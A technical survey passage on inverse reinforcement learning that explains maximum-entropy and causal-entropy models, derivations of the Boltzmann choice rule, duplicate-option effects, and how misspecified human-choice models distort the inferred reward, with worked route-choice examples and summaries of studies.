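p(θ | D) ∝ p(θ) exp(n(θ·f̃ − ln Z(θ)))

where n is the number of demonstrations. With a flat prior and four walks, the posterior probability that θ is negative, so that the person actually prefers busy routes, is about 0.09. After 400 walks it is practically zero. The exponential in this posterior comes from multiplying likelihoods. Gleave and Toyer draw the same line between the two approaches. They describe Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning as going beyond a point estimate to a posterior, at the price of being hard to scale.

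### Texts that describe a distribution over reward functions

Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduce entropy methods as a way "to obtain a distribution over potential reward functions". But in the next subsection they correctly explain that the 2008 method recovers a distribution over trajectories, and they treat reward posteriors separately under Bayesian methods. Their formula also mistakenly sums over only the demonstrated trajectories. Taken literally, that problem has a trivial solution, because giving every demonstration equal weight matches the averages and maximizes entropy, so all the reward weights would be zero.

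The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* contains the same misdescription, but its derivation ends with a maximum-likelihood formula for a single vector of weights. An older survey that the textbook recommends, *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), has the correct wording, "a distribution over behaviors". So does *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026), which still uses the 2008 model as a component.

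Two ambiguities are easy to confuse here: many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and many distributions over paths fit the same feature averages. Maximising entropy resolves the second by selecting a unique path distribution. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, nevertheless describe the method as finding the "most non-committal reward function" and say that it leads to a unique solution for the reward parameters. These parameters, the feature weights, are unique only if no weighted combination of the features has the same total along every path.

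Even then, the uniqueness comes from the choice of features. Suppose every walk starts and ends outside the park, and we add 5 to the reward whenever the walker enters the park and subtract 5 whenever the walker leaves. The total reward for each complete walk stays the same, so the model predicts the same behaviour. Gleave and Toyer prove that such changes, called potential-based shaping, never alter the model's choice probabilities. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) accordingly treats rewards in maximum-entropy methods as only partially identified. A feature list that cannot express the shaped reward function hides this ambiguity by excluding that function without evidence against it.

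### What the entropy argument supports

The maximum-entropy argument does support a prediction of behaviour, because among all distributions over paths that match the observed averages, the exponential one adds no preference between paths beyond what those averages require.

The maximum-entropy distribution also has a worst-case guarantee. Suppose a forecaster knows only that a person's average quietness is 1.5 and must give probabilities for the person's next route. The forecast is scored by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the route taken. The maximum-entropy forecast has an expected loss of 0.90 for any true route probabilities with that average, because its logarithm is linear in quietness.

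The forecast 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7 has the same average. Its expected loss is only 0.67 if the person takes the main road a quarter of the time and the park otherwise, but 1.33 if the person divides the walks equally between river and park. No forecast has a worst-case expected loss below 0.90, because the true probabilities might be the maximum-entropy ones, and every other forecast does worse against those. Gleave and Toyer state the general result as a game against an adversary who picks the true distribution from those consistent with the data. *Discriminative System Identification via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* credits this interpretation to Topsøe (1979) and to Grünwald and Dawid (2004).

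The guarantee assumes that the feature averages are exactly right, and it concerns only forecasts of behaviour, so it gives no reason to think that θ·f is what the person values. The separate guarantee that the learner will earn as much reward as the demonstrator follows from matching the averages, not from maximising entropy, so the forecast 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7 would satisfy it equally well.

Many later methods replace the weighted sum of features with a neural network. Gleave and Toyer point out that the maximum-entropy justification then no longer applies, because there is no fixed list of averages to match. Maximum likelihood still seems to work well in practice, though. In these methods the exponential form is an assumption about behaviour, as it was for Ramachandran and Amir.

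### Loosening the constraints

Four walks are too few to be certain that a person's long-run average is 1.5. One remedy is to require only that the predicted average lie within some margin ε of the observed one. With a margin of 0.1, the entropy is greatest at 1.4, the allowed average nearest to 1, and θ falls from 0.83 to 0.64. With a margin of 0.5 or more, θ is zero and the three routes are equally likely.

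Ziebart and colleagues cite the general result from Dudík and Schapire (2006). Loosening the constraints is equivalent to maximising

θ·f̃ − ln Z(θ) − Σ εⱼ|θⱼ|

The last term is an l1 penalty, which grows in proportion to each weight's absolute size, and grows faster for features whose averages are less certain. In their experiments, Ziebart and colleagues used a fitting algorithm with a similar effect.

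The penalised weights are also the most probable weights under a Laplace prior, which peaks sharply at zero and, for a single feature, has density proportional to exp(−nε|θ|). For n = 4 walks and a margin of ε = 0.1, that is exp(−0.4|θ|). This formally supplies the missing prior, but the method reports only the peak of the resulting posterior and discards its width. The prior also depends on the number of demonstrations. Sampling error shrinks as 1/√n, so if the margin shrinks with it, nε grows as √n and the prior becomes narrower as more demonstrations arrive. That makes little sense for a belief held before seeing any demonstrations.

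### Three paths from A to B

Ziebart and colleagues used a small example to compare their model with the choice rule of the 2007 paper. Three paths with equal reward lead from A to B. At the first fork, one road is path 3 and the other leads to a second fork, where paths 1 and 2 separate.

The maximum-entropy distribution over paths gives each path a probability of one third. The 2007 rule instead assigns probabilities at each fork, valuing each road by the best path beyond it. The two roads at the first fork have equal value, so each gets 50 percent. One leads to path 3, and the other leads to a second fork, where paths 1 and 2 get 25 percent each. The rule gives different probabilities for the return trip from B to A, although the roads and their rewards are the same.

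Boltzmann choices at each fork can also give the three paths equal probability if we change how we value a road. We replace the best reward beyond it with the logarithm of the sum of exp(reward) over all the paths beyond it. This "soft" value depends on the number of paths as well as their rewards. If each path has reward 0, path 3 has value 0 and the road with two continuations has value ln 2, so the Boltzmann rule gives that road probability two thirds.

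Researchers on text labelling had already found the same defect in locally normalised models, and they call it label bias. In such a model, the path with the highest reward may not be the most probable, because it may come after many forks. The maximum-entropy model's equal thirds, however, depend on how the paths are counted. If a map listed path 3 twice, once for each side of the street, the model would give it a total probability of one half, because the maximum-entropy principle takes the list of paths as given.

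### The taxi study

The main test used location data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered over 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. Ziebart and colleagues represented the road network with more than 300,000 segments and described each path by 22 features, such as miles of motorway and number of hard left turns. They divided the data into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30 percent as too short, too circular or too noisy. They trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on the remaining 7,403 trips. All drivers shared one set of weights, and the models received each trip's start and end points as input.

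Such a network has too many paths for any computer to list, so the algorithm works backwards from the destination, computing the normaliser for each segment from those of the segments that follow it. These normalisers give the probability of each turn. A forward pass then uses the turn probabilities to compute how often a driver is expected to use each segment under the model, which is all the fitting step needs.

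| Model | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | none |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | none |
| Action-based choice, most likely path | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based choice, cheapest path | 77.74% | 50.75% | none |
| Maximum entropy over paths | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Maximum margin planning, an earlier method, looks for weights that score the demonstrated path above the alternatives by a clear margin. It predicts a path but gives no probabilities. The two action-based rows use the same fitted weights, the first to find the most likely path and the second to find the path with the highest total reward.

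Ziebart and colleagues report that their model's advantage is statistically significant on every measure. As a predictor of single routes, it is only about 1.5 percentage points better than the action-based model, and about 1 point better than the highest-reward path under that model's weights. The difference in log probability, the measure that the worst-case argument addresses, is larger in practical terms. The maximum-entropy model gave the observed paths nearly three times the probability, on a geometric average.

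The comparison of log probabilities has two weaknesses. Ziebart and colleagues describe the figures as probabilities of training paths in the text but of withheld paths in the caption. They also trained their model only on a limited class of reasonably good paths. If they normalised over that class when testing, and the action-based model had to spread its probability more widely, part of their model's advantage came from the restriction.

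### Why random transitions broke the derivation

On a road network, a turn leads where the driver expects. In many other problems, the result of an action is partly a matter of luck, and a path then records the luck along with the choices. For this case Ziebart and colleagues proposed the approximation

P(ζ | θ) ≈ exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ) × (the probabilities of the transitions along ζ)

They obtained it by treating all the random outcomes as fixed in advance, applying the deterministic model to each possible set of outcomes, and averaging the results. They then assumed that randomness has a limited effect on behaviour and that the normaliser is the same for every set of outcomes.

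Consider a person who can take a reward of 1 for certain or gamble on a fair coin, with a reward of 3 for heads and −100 for tails. The gamble's expected reward is −48.5. The model is wrong even before the approximation. It predicts that the person gambles with probability 0.88 if the coin is going to land heads and almost never if it is going to land tails, which averages to 0.44. Only someone who knew the result beforehand would behave like this. With the approximation, the certain option has weight e¹ = 2.7, the winning gamble has weight 0.5 × e³ = 10.0, and the losing gamble has almost none. The predicted probability of gambling rises to 0.79, and almost all of the predicted gambles win.

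Gleave and Toyer give a similar example, simplified from Ziebart's doctoral thesis, in which an agent chooses between a safe path and a risky shortcut. They explain the fault by splitting the entropy of a trajectory into the entropy of the agent's choices and the entropy of the environment's responses. Maximising the sum favours actions merely because their outcomes are uncertain.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, removed the second part. Causal entropy is the sum, over time steps, of the expected entropy of the action given the state at that time. It depends only on what the person could know when choosing. Maximising it subject to the same feature averages gives a policy that Gleave and Toyer write as

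π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

V(s) = ln Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) = θ·f(s, a) + γ × (expected value of V at the next state)

Here f(s, a) gives the features of a single step, γ is the discount factor, and V is the soft value from the three-path example. The weights θ are again the multipliers of the feature constraints. The essential change is in the third line, which averages over the random outcomes before exponentiating. In the coin example, Q is 1 for the certain reward and −48.5 for the gamble, so the predicted probability of gambling is almost zero. With deterministic transitions, the equations reduce to the 2008 model.

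Snoswell and colleagues instead kept the 2008 formula and looked for a rigorous derivation of it. They minimised relative entropy from a base measure that weights each trajectory by its transition probabilities alone, rather than maximising entropy. With the same feature constraints, the solution is exactly the base measure times exp(θ·f), divided by a normaliser. This derivation does not require the assumption of limited randomness, and it makes the base measure explicit.

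This repairs the derivation but does not change the predictions. In the coin example, the probability of gambling is still 0.79. The minimisation is over all trajectory distributions, including those in which a fair coin nearly always lands heads, which no person can bring about. A policy taken from the fitted model therefore may not reproduce the demonstrated averages in the real environment, so the guarantee of equal reward can also fail. Causal entropy is the better foundation for predicting choices under uncertainty.

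Snoswell and colleagues also found that the published algorithms for the 2008 model only approximate its expected features, which the original authors confirmed. An exact algorithm improved the learned rewards in Snoswell and colleagues' experiments.

### Finite data and the state of the theory in 2026

Random transitions also make the duality with maximum likelihood inexact. Suppose an expert accepts a sensible gamble on a fair coin ten times and wins seven. Matching the observed feature averages means matching the lucky seven wins, whereas the likelihood of the expert's choices depends only on the decision to gamble. Gleave and Toyer note that their proof of equivalence requires the demonstrated transition frequencies to match the true probabilities exactly, which they do not in a finite sample.

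*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) compares maximum likelihood with the "min-max" formulation behind maximum causal entropy, which seeks the reward function under which the expert falls least short of the best policy, counting both reward and entropy. The two agree when the expert's full distribution is known, or with finite data if transitions are deterministic. Otherwise they differ by a term for the expert's luck, which sums the value of each state reached minus the value expected beforehand. The min-max problem remains convex, so any local optimum is global. The likelihood problem need not be convex, as Ziebart and colleagues mentioned in a footnote in 2008.

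Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that, for rewards linear in the features, the error of the min-max estimate falls as 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. They measure the error by the squared error in the weights θ and by how much the relative entropy between the expert's trajectories and the learned ones exceeds the minimum the reward class allows. Earlier guarantees for related measures fell only as 1/√n, so halving the bound took four times as many demonstrations rather than twice as many. The new bounds hold even if no reward function in the class explains the expert. The measure of error in θ gives little weight to directions that hardly affect behaviour, since demonstrations provide little information about them. The bounds limit how far a single fitted θ may lie from the best one in the class, and the proof uses no prior over reward functions.

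## Reward-rational choice: deriving and testing the human choice rule

Ramachandran and Amir assumed an exponential choice rule, and Ziebart and colleagues derived an exponential rule for whole paths from measured feature averages. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, gave a maximum-entropy derivation of the Boltzmann choice rule itself. The derivation describes a person who, on average, falls short of the best available reward by a known amount. They also extended the rule from demonstrations to many other kinds of feedback a person could give a robot.

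### Feedback as a choice from a set of options

Jeon and colleagues treat each piece of feedback as a choice. Sometimes the options are explicit, as when a person sees two trajectories and picks one. Often they are implicit, as when a person demonstrates a task and in effect picks one trajectory from all possible trajectories. A learner cannot compute the reward of a push or a sentence, so each option needs a "grounding", which translates it into robot behaviour.

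| Feedback | Options | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories shown | The trajectory itself |
| Demonstration | All trajectories | The trajectory itself |
| Physical correction | All pushes the person could give | The robot's planned trajectory, deformed by the push |
| Switching off | Switch off or do nothing | Stopping or carrying on |
| Instruction | All instructions the person might give | Any trajectory that fits the instruction, with equal probability |
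| Reward or punishment | +1 or −1 | What the robot did, or what the person expected |

The person picks option c with probability proportional to exp(βr(c)), where r(c) is the expected reward of the behaviour that c stands for. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over reward functions from the observed choice. Suppose a robot considers two reward functions equally probable. Carrying on is worth 2 less than stopping under the first and 2 more under the second. With β = 1, a person would switch the robot off with probability 0.88 under the first and 0.12 under the second. If the person switches it off, the robot should assign probability 0.88 to carrying on being worse than stopping.

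The options the person passed over also carry information. A robot that never moves obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stay still would have said so. A learner that normalises over all possible instructions takes this into account. But it has to guess what those instructions are, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess about an implicit set of options may lead to worse inferences.

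The reward-rational choice simulations compared types of feedback and did not test the choice rule. Demonstrations narrowed down the reward function quickly at first, and comparisons were better for refining it later. The simulated person always chose the best option, which is how the choice rule behaves in the limit of infinite β.

### Deriving the rule from an expected shortfall

Herbert Simon proposed that people with limited abilities "satisfice", meaning that they accept an option that is good enough. Jeon and colleagues represent this by a constraint on the expected reward:

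Σ p(c) r(c) = max r − ε

Here ε is the expected shortfall from the best option. Among all distributions that satisfy the constraint, they take the one with the greatest entropy. This is the problem already solved for the three walking routes, with the required mean m equal to max r − ε. The solution is the Boltzmann choice rule, with whatever β produces the shortfall. For the "quiet" rewards of 0, 1 and 2:

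| Shortfall ε | β | Main road, river, park |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.38 | 0.01, 0.08, 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.12, 0.27, 0.62 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| 1.5 | −0.83 | 0.62, 0.27, 0.12 |

Under the Boltzmann rule, the derivative of the expected reward with respect to β is the variance of the reward. The variance is positive unless all options are equally good, so each shortfall corresponds to exactly one β, and β rises as ε falls. As ε approaches zero, β grows without limit. The largest possible shortfall is the gap between the best and worst options, which is 2 here. (The paper prints this gap with the wrong sign, but nothing depends on it.)

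The constraint is an equality. If an observer knew only that the shortfall was at most ε, the solution would be the same for any ε up to 1. For larger ε, three equal probabilities would satisfy the constraint, so β would be zero rather than negative.

Jeon and colleagues conclude that satisficing and Boltzmann rationality are equivalent, which is true for their constraint but not for Simon's original idea of satisficing. Suppose a walker accepts any route with a reward of at least 1 and divides the walks evenly between the river and the park. The shortfall is 0.5. For that shortfall, the Boltzmann rule gives the main road a probability of 0.12, but this walker never takes it. The rule is a forecast for an observer whose only information about how the person chooses is the shortfall.

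### What the derivation gives a learner

The derivation lets an observer who knows only the expected shortfall use the Boltzmann rule as the likelihood of the person's choice under each candidate reward function. Bayes' rule then combines this likelihood with a prior to give a posterior over reward functions. The derivation maximizes the entropy of the person's choices, so the prior over reward functions must be chosen separately.

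Jeon and colleagues use the same β for every candidate reward function in their formula for the posterior. This is a further assumption, because the same shortfall can imply different values of β for different reward functions. Suppose a third reward function, "greenery", scores the main road 0 and both the river and the park 2. A shortfall of 0.5 then implies β = 0.20 for "greenery", compared with 0.83 for "quiet". After one walk through the park, an observer with equal priors on "quiet" and "greenery" would give "quiet" a probability of 0.62 with ε fixed at 0.5 for both, or 0.57 with β fixed at 0.83 for both.

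It is also hard to see how a learner could know ε. The shortfall depends on the reward function the learner is trying to find, so watching the person does not reveal it. One remedy is to watch people on tasks whose rewards are known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes earlier work of this kind, including a method that uses the knowledge that hitting obstacles is bad to estimate a driver's expertise. A β estimated this way carries over to a new task only if the person is equally reliable there and the rewards have the same units.

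### Other routes to the same rule

Psychologists and economists had derived the Boltzmann choice rule long before, from different assumptions. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) reviews several of these derivations and adds one.

Duncan Luce assumed in 1959 that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available (independence of irrelevant alternatives). It follows that every option has a positive weight and that people choose in proportion to the weights. The weights need not be exponential in reward, since a walker who chose in proportion to 1 + r would also satisfy Luce's axiom, with probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The Boltzmann rule follows if the odds also depend only on the difference between the two rewards and rise with that difference. β is then the change in log odds per unit of reward.

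In random utility models, which Daniel McFadden developed for economics, the person adds random noise to each reward and takes the option with the highest total. If the noise terms are independent and follow the same Gumbel distribution (a bell-shaped curve with a longer right tail), the choice probabilities are exactly Boltzmann, and β is the inverse of the noise's scale. For β = 0.83, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.5, three quarters of the gap in reward between the best and worst routes. John Yellott proved in 1977 that, with three or more options and independent, identically distributed noise, choices satisfy Luce's axiom only if the noise is Gumbel.

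The noise may represent the person's mistakes, or reasons for choosing that the observer cannot see. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel behaviour, gives the example of someone who often stays at home. In a model, this may appear as a preference for being at home when the real reason is childcare or a lack of usable transport. In that case the person has made no mistake, so calling β a measure of rationality would be misleading.

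Filip Matejka and Alisdair McKay (2015) modeled attention with a person who is unsure of the rewards and can learn more, but incurs a penalty proportional to the information gained. Under the best strategy, the probability of each choice is proportional to a reference probability times exp(βr), where β is the inverse of the penalty per unit of information. The plain Boltzmann rule is the special case in which all the reference probabilities are equal.

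| Route | Main assumption | Meaning of β |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | The observer knows only the expected shortfall | The multiplier that gives this shortfall |
| Luce's axiom, with odds that depend on reward differences | Other options do not affect the odds | Log odds per unit of reward |
| Random utility | Independent Gumbel noise | Inverse of the noise scale |
| Rational inattention | Information has a price | Inverse of the price |

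A later section takes up a thermodynamic route, in which the person pays for deliberation in energy or similar resources.

### The axioms of 2026

Pitis wanted to know which principles would oblige an agent to follow the rule, and proposed four axioms:

1. **Expected utility.** The agent ranks lotteries over fixed plans by their expected utility. In a fixed plan only the environment is random, never the agent's own choice.
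2. **Dynamic consistency.** After committing to an action, the agent ranks the possible continuations as it would rank the complete plans.
3. **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The odds between two actions depend only on the difference in their Q-values. In addition, the probability of an action depends only on how much value the agent would lose if that action became unavailable.
4. **Monotonicity.** A better action is more probable than a worse one, and improving an action never lowers the value of having the choice.

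Suppose there are at least three actions, all discount factors lie below some bound smaller than 1, and the agent averages over the environment's randomness in the usual way even when it will have further choices to make. Given the first two axioms, Pitis proves that the agent satisfies the other two if and only if there is a positive β for which

π(a) = exp(βQ(a)) / Σ exp(βQ(b)) and V = (1/β) ln Σ exp(βQ(b))

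Here π(a) is the probability of action a, the sums run over the available actions b, and V is the value of having the choice. The same policy maximises the expected Q-value plus 1/β times the entropy of the choice.

To derive π, suppose in the walking example that an advantage of one unit multiplies the odds by 2.30. The river is one unit better than the main road, and the park is one unit better than the river, so the park's two-unit advantage over the main road must make it 2.30 × 2.30, or about 5.3, times as probable. Doubling the advantage must therefore square the factor, and more generally, adding advantages must multiply their factors. The only increasing functions that do this are exponentials.

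The argument for V relies on the condition about lost value, which Pitis introduced and describes as a strong assumption. For the three routes with β = 0.83, V is 2.58, although the best route by itself is worth 2. The expected reward is 1.5, and the remaining 1.08 is a bonus equal to the entropy, 0.90, divided by β. Pitis interprets this bonus as the value of being able to choose. A learner who observes a single choice among known rewards needs only the formula for π. The bonus matters when a person's present choice depends on how they value later choices, as in maximum causal entropy.

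Pitis offers the axioms as principles for designing agents, and they are not evidence that people behave this way. With only two options, any rule that makes the better one more likely to be chosen and depends on the difference in value satisfies the condition on odds, so the axioms do not imply an exponential form for pairwise comparisons. They also do not determine β.

Pitis takes the agreement among so many derivations as a sign that the Boltzmann form is important. But Luce's argument, Yellott's theorem and the new axioms all assume independence of irrelevant alternatives. If people violate this condition, all three fail as descriptions of human choice.

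### Copies of an option

Gérard Debreu raised such a case in 1960. Suppose a traveller is indifferent between a car and a red bus and takes each with probability 1/2. The bus company then adds a blue bus that differs only in colour. Under the Boltzmann rule, the three options are equally probable, so the probability of the car falls to 1/3, although the traveller has no new reason to avoid it. Pitis applies this to a language model that chooses among eleven equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. Together, the paraphrases get a probability of 91 percent.

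Maximum entropy has the same problem, as in the example of the path listed twice on a map. When the options differ in reward, it also matters whether the modeller fixes β or the shortfall ε. Suppose the park has two gates and the observer lists each as a separate route with a reward of 2. With β fixed at 0.83, the total probability of the park rises from 0.62 to 0.76. With ε fixed at 0.5, it rises only to 0.64, because β falls to 0.41. The odds of the river over the main road also fall, from 2.3 to 1.5, which contradicts Luce's axiom. The maximum-entropy argument and Luce's axiom agree on the form of the rule for a single set of options but give different predictions when the set changes.

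The problem is worse for a robot arm or a moving person, because trajectories form a continuum in which almost every option has close neighbours. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, proposed dividing the exponential by the density of similar options:

p(ξ) ∝ exp(R(ξ)) / (total similarity of ξ to all trajectories)

Here ξ is a trajectory and R(ξ) is its reward. The similarity of two trajectories decreases with the distance between their features. If two of three equally good options are identical and the third is very different, each copy has twice the density of the third, so the two copies together get probability 1/2 and the third option gets 1/2.

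This is still an exponential of the reward, but with a base measure inversely proportional to the density. Minimising relative entropy from that base measure, with the expected reward fixed, would give the same formula up to the factor β. The duplicates problem therefore concerns the base measure, which an entropy argument requires as an input. Jeon and colleagues include a base measure in their definition of entropy but do not specify it.

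Bobu and colleagues tested the two rules on people recruited online, who each chose a path around an obstacle. In the control condition there was one good path on the left and one on the right, and 47.5 percent of participants went left. Other participants saw two more good paths on the right. The Boltzmann rule predicts that the share going left will fall to 23 percent, while LESS predicts that it will stay at 47.5 percent. The observed share was 41 percent.

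The difference was statistically significant for the Boltzmann prediction but not for the LESS prediction. But only 37 people made the second choice, so an approximate 95 percent interval for the true share runs from 25 to 57 percent. The data are evidence against the plain Boltzmann rule, but they cannot show that similar options have no effect. Both rules also predicted that participants would use the three paths on the right equally, but participants somewhat preferred one of them.

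Bobu and colleagues simulated demonstrations from each rule, then inferred the reward using each rule. For demonstrations from either rule, inference was more accurate when the learner used that same rule. A learner using Boltzmann inference infers too little from a demonstration with many similar alternatives, because they all add to the normaliser, and too much from one with few.

Twelve people then guided a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, in one task keeping it away from a laptop. The learner approximated the normaliser with random sets of trajectories. In the laptop task, LESS gave more consistent posteriors than the Boltzmann rule from a single demonstration when the sets held 10, 30 or 100 trajectories, but the difference was not significant with 300 or 1,000. When the learner pooled the demonstrations, the Boltzmann rule was more consistent with the smallest sets. Nobody knew the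 participants' true reward functions, so the study measured consistency rather than accuracy.

McFadden's nested logit is an older remedy. The modeller sorts similar options into groups, and a separate parameter μ governs the choice between groups. If μ is a tenth of the β used within groups, the ten paraphrases together have a 56 percent chance of being chosen instead of 91 percent. The modeller has to know in advance which options belong together.

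### Behaviour cannot separate reward from irrationality

LESS and the Boltzmann rule both assume that a person tends to choose what is better. Armstrong and Mindermann investigated what a learner could infer without this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", any function that turns reward functions into policies. The planner includes all of the person's biases and limitations. The learner knows the person's complete policy and tries to recover the reward function and the planner from it.

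This is impossible, because for any policy and any reward function there is a planner that connects them. Armstrong and Mindermann give three pairs that fit every policy:

- a planner that ignores rewards and always follows this policy, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a greedy planner, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else;
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward function.

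The proof is trivial, but the result has serious consequences. Observing the person in more environments does not remove the ambiguity, and a machine that acts on a wrong decomposition could do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, for any policy the machine might follow, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations does not rule out such pairs. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, and the three pairs above contain little else, so they are among the simplest. A reasonable account of the person, with realistic biases, is likely to be longer. There is also another pair of about the same length as that account,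 with the opposite reward function and a planner that seeks low reward. The argument is semi-formal because program length depends on the programming language, and an artificial language could reverse the result.

Under the Boltzmann rule, too, different combinations of β and reward function can give the same choice probabilities. A walker with β = 0.83 and the reward function "quiet" takes the three routes with the same probabilities as a walker with β = −0.83 and the reward function "speed". Route data therefore cannot distinguish a person who likes quiet from a person who likes speed and consistently chooses badly. Researchers exclude the second possibility by requiring β to be positive.

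Jeon and colleagues' derivation does not avoid the impossibility result, because it assumes that the person's expected reward, measured by their own reward function, is within a known distance of the best. Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions, because observation alone cannot supply them. They think people share many of these assumptions, since we often agree about when somebody is acting irrationally.

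### How far a wrong choice model distorts the reward

Any usable model of human choice will be partly wrong, and *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) identifies which errors are harmless. In its framework, the person's behaviour comes from one model and the learner assumes another. With unlimited data, the learner settles on a reward function that would produce the observed behaviour under the assumed model. The error is harmless if this reward function has the same optimal policies as the true one or, by a stricter standard, ranks all policies in the same order.

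Under the cruder rule from the first section, a walker takes the best route with probability 0.8 and each of the others with probability 0.1. A learner who assumes the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 will infer rewards of 0, 0 and 2.08 for the main road, the river and the park, instead of 0, 1 and 2. The learner still ranks the park first but ranks the river and the main road equally. In general, the Boltzmann model recovers the right optimal policies whenever every action has nonzero probability and the best actions in each state are the most probable. Assuming that the person behaves optimally is much less robust.

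An error in β does even less damage. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that it only rescales the inferred reward, so the ranking of policies stays the same. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for maximum causal entropy, an error in the weight on entropy is the only kind guaranteed to preserve the ranking, and describes the Boltzmann case as similar.

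The scale matters again when a learner combines several kinds of feedback, each with its own β, as Jeon and colleagues propose. If the learner overestimates β for corrections but not for comparisons, it gives the corrections too much weight.

None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or to wrong beliefs about how the environment responds. In the earlier junction example, a café (reward 1) is on the left and a lake (reward 2) is two steps away on the right. If the walker's discount factor is 0.4, the Q-values are 0.4 for left and 0.32 for right, so with β = 1 the walker turns left slightly more often. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 underestimates the walker's impatience. With the café's reward fixed at 1, it must give the lake a reward of 1.01 to explain the walker's choices.

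*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines how large an effect an error can have, rather than whether it is harmless. It concludes that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. The Boltzmann rule shows one way this can happen. If β is 1 and a person chooses the better of two options with probability 0.99, the inferred difference in reward is 4.6. Raising that probability to 0.999, a change of less than one percentage point, increases the inferred difference by half, to 6.9.

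*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) identifies assumptions under which the error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model, so a better model guarantees a tighter bound. Experiments on control tasks with simulated and human data support the theory. The two results are compatible because this bound requires conditions that exclude the worst cases. Whether real human errors satisfy those conditions is an empirical question.

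Systematic biases harm reward inference more than random mistakes do. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated biases by changing the equation that defines the Q-values. Inference was much worse when the learner treated a systematically biased person as a Boltzmann chooser. The learner could often infer the reward well if it identified the right type of bias, even without knowing its exact strength.

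Chan and colleagues also found that an irrational person can reveal more about the reward than a perfectly rational one, if the irrationality is modelled correctly. A perfectly rational walker takes the park route every time, whether the river is worth 0 or 1.9. A Boltzmann walker sometimes takes the other routes, and how often they do so indicates how much worse those routes are. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes a related point, excluding perfectly deterministic experts because randomness in the expert's policy makes the reward identifiable.

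More recent work has not removed the basic difficulty. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* presents a fast method that assumes the Boltzmann form and gives finite-sample bounds on estimation error within that model. When people follow some other rule, the fitted reward is still well defined, but it may not be the reward they are acting on.

### People who use habits, learn or teach

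Some departures from the rule depend on what the person is doing. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied people who plan with ready-made routines. Someone crossing a city may choose between walking and a taxi without considering borrowing a friend's bicycle. A learner that assumes the person chose among all possible journeys may infer that they enjoy riding in taxis.

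Their model applies the Boltzmann rule to routines as well as single steps, and adds up the probabilities of every combination of routines that could have produced the observed steps. In a simulated taxi game, it found the right reward function where standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning failed. It also greatly improved predictions of the goals of people playing Wikispeedia, a game in which players follow links from one Wikipedia article to another. The amount of computation can grow exponentially with the number of places where a routine may end.

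Some people do not yet know what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods for modelling suboptimal people assume that a person's policy is fixed over time. A newcomer to the neighbourhood may try the main road several times before discovering the park. A reward learner with a fixed β would give the early walks as much weight as the later ones.

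A teacher departs from the rule on purpose. *Showing versus Doing* models a teacher who picks a demonstration with probability proportional to the observer's posterior for the true reward function, raised to a power α. The observer computes this posterior assuming that the demonstrator is simply doing the task. For a walker with the reward function "quiet" and α = 2, the probability of choosing the park rises from 0.62 to 0.72, and the main road falls from 0.12 to 0.03, because that route would suggest "speed".

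In the paper's first experiment, 59 people moved through a grid with three possible goals. Some only had to reach the goal, and others had to show a partner where it was. When two routes led to the same goal, those showing a partner took the more revealing route an average of 1.82 times out of 3, compared with 1.05 for the others.

The second experiment used a board on which coloured tiles were either safe or cost points. People doing the task took direct routes, while people teaching it made detours over safe coloured tiles and sometimes looped back and forth across them. Under the Boltzmann rule, these loops are poor demonstrations because they earn nothing. Even so, a standard algorithm that assumed the teachers were just doing the task recovered the rewards more accurately from their routes than from those of people who actually were. The inference worked despite the wrong model of the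 demonstrator because the teachers chose their actions with a naive observer in mind.

### Why researchers keep the rule

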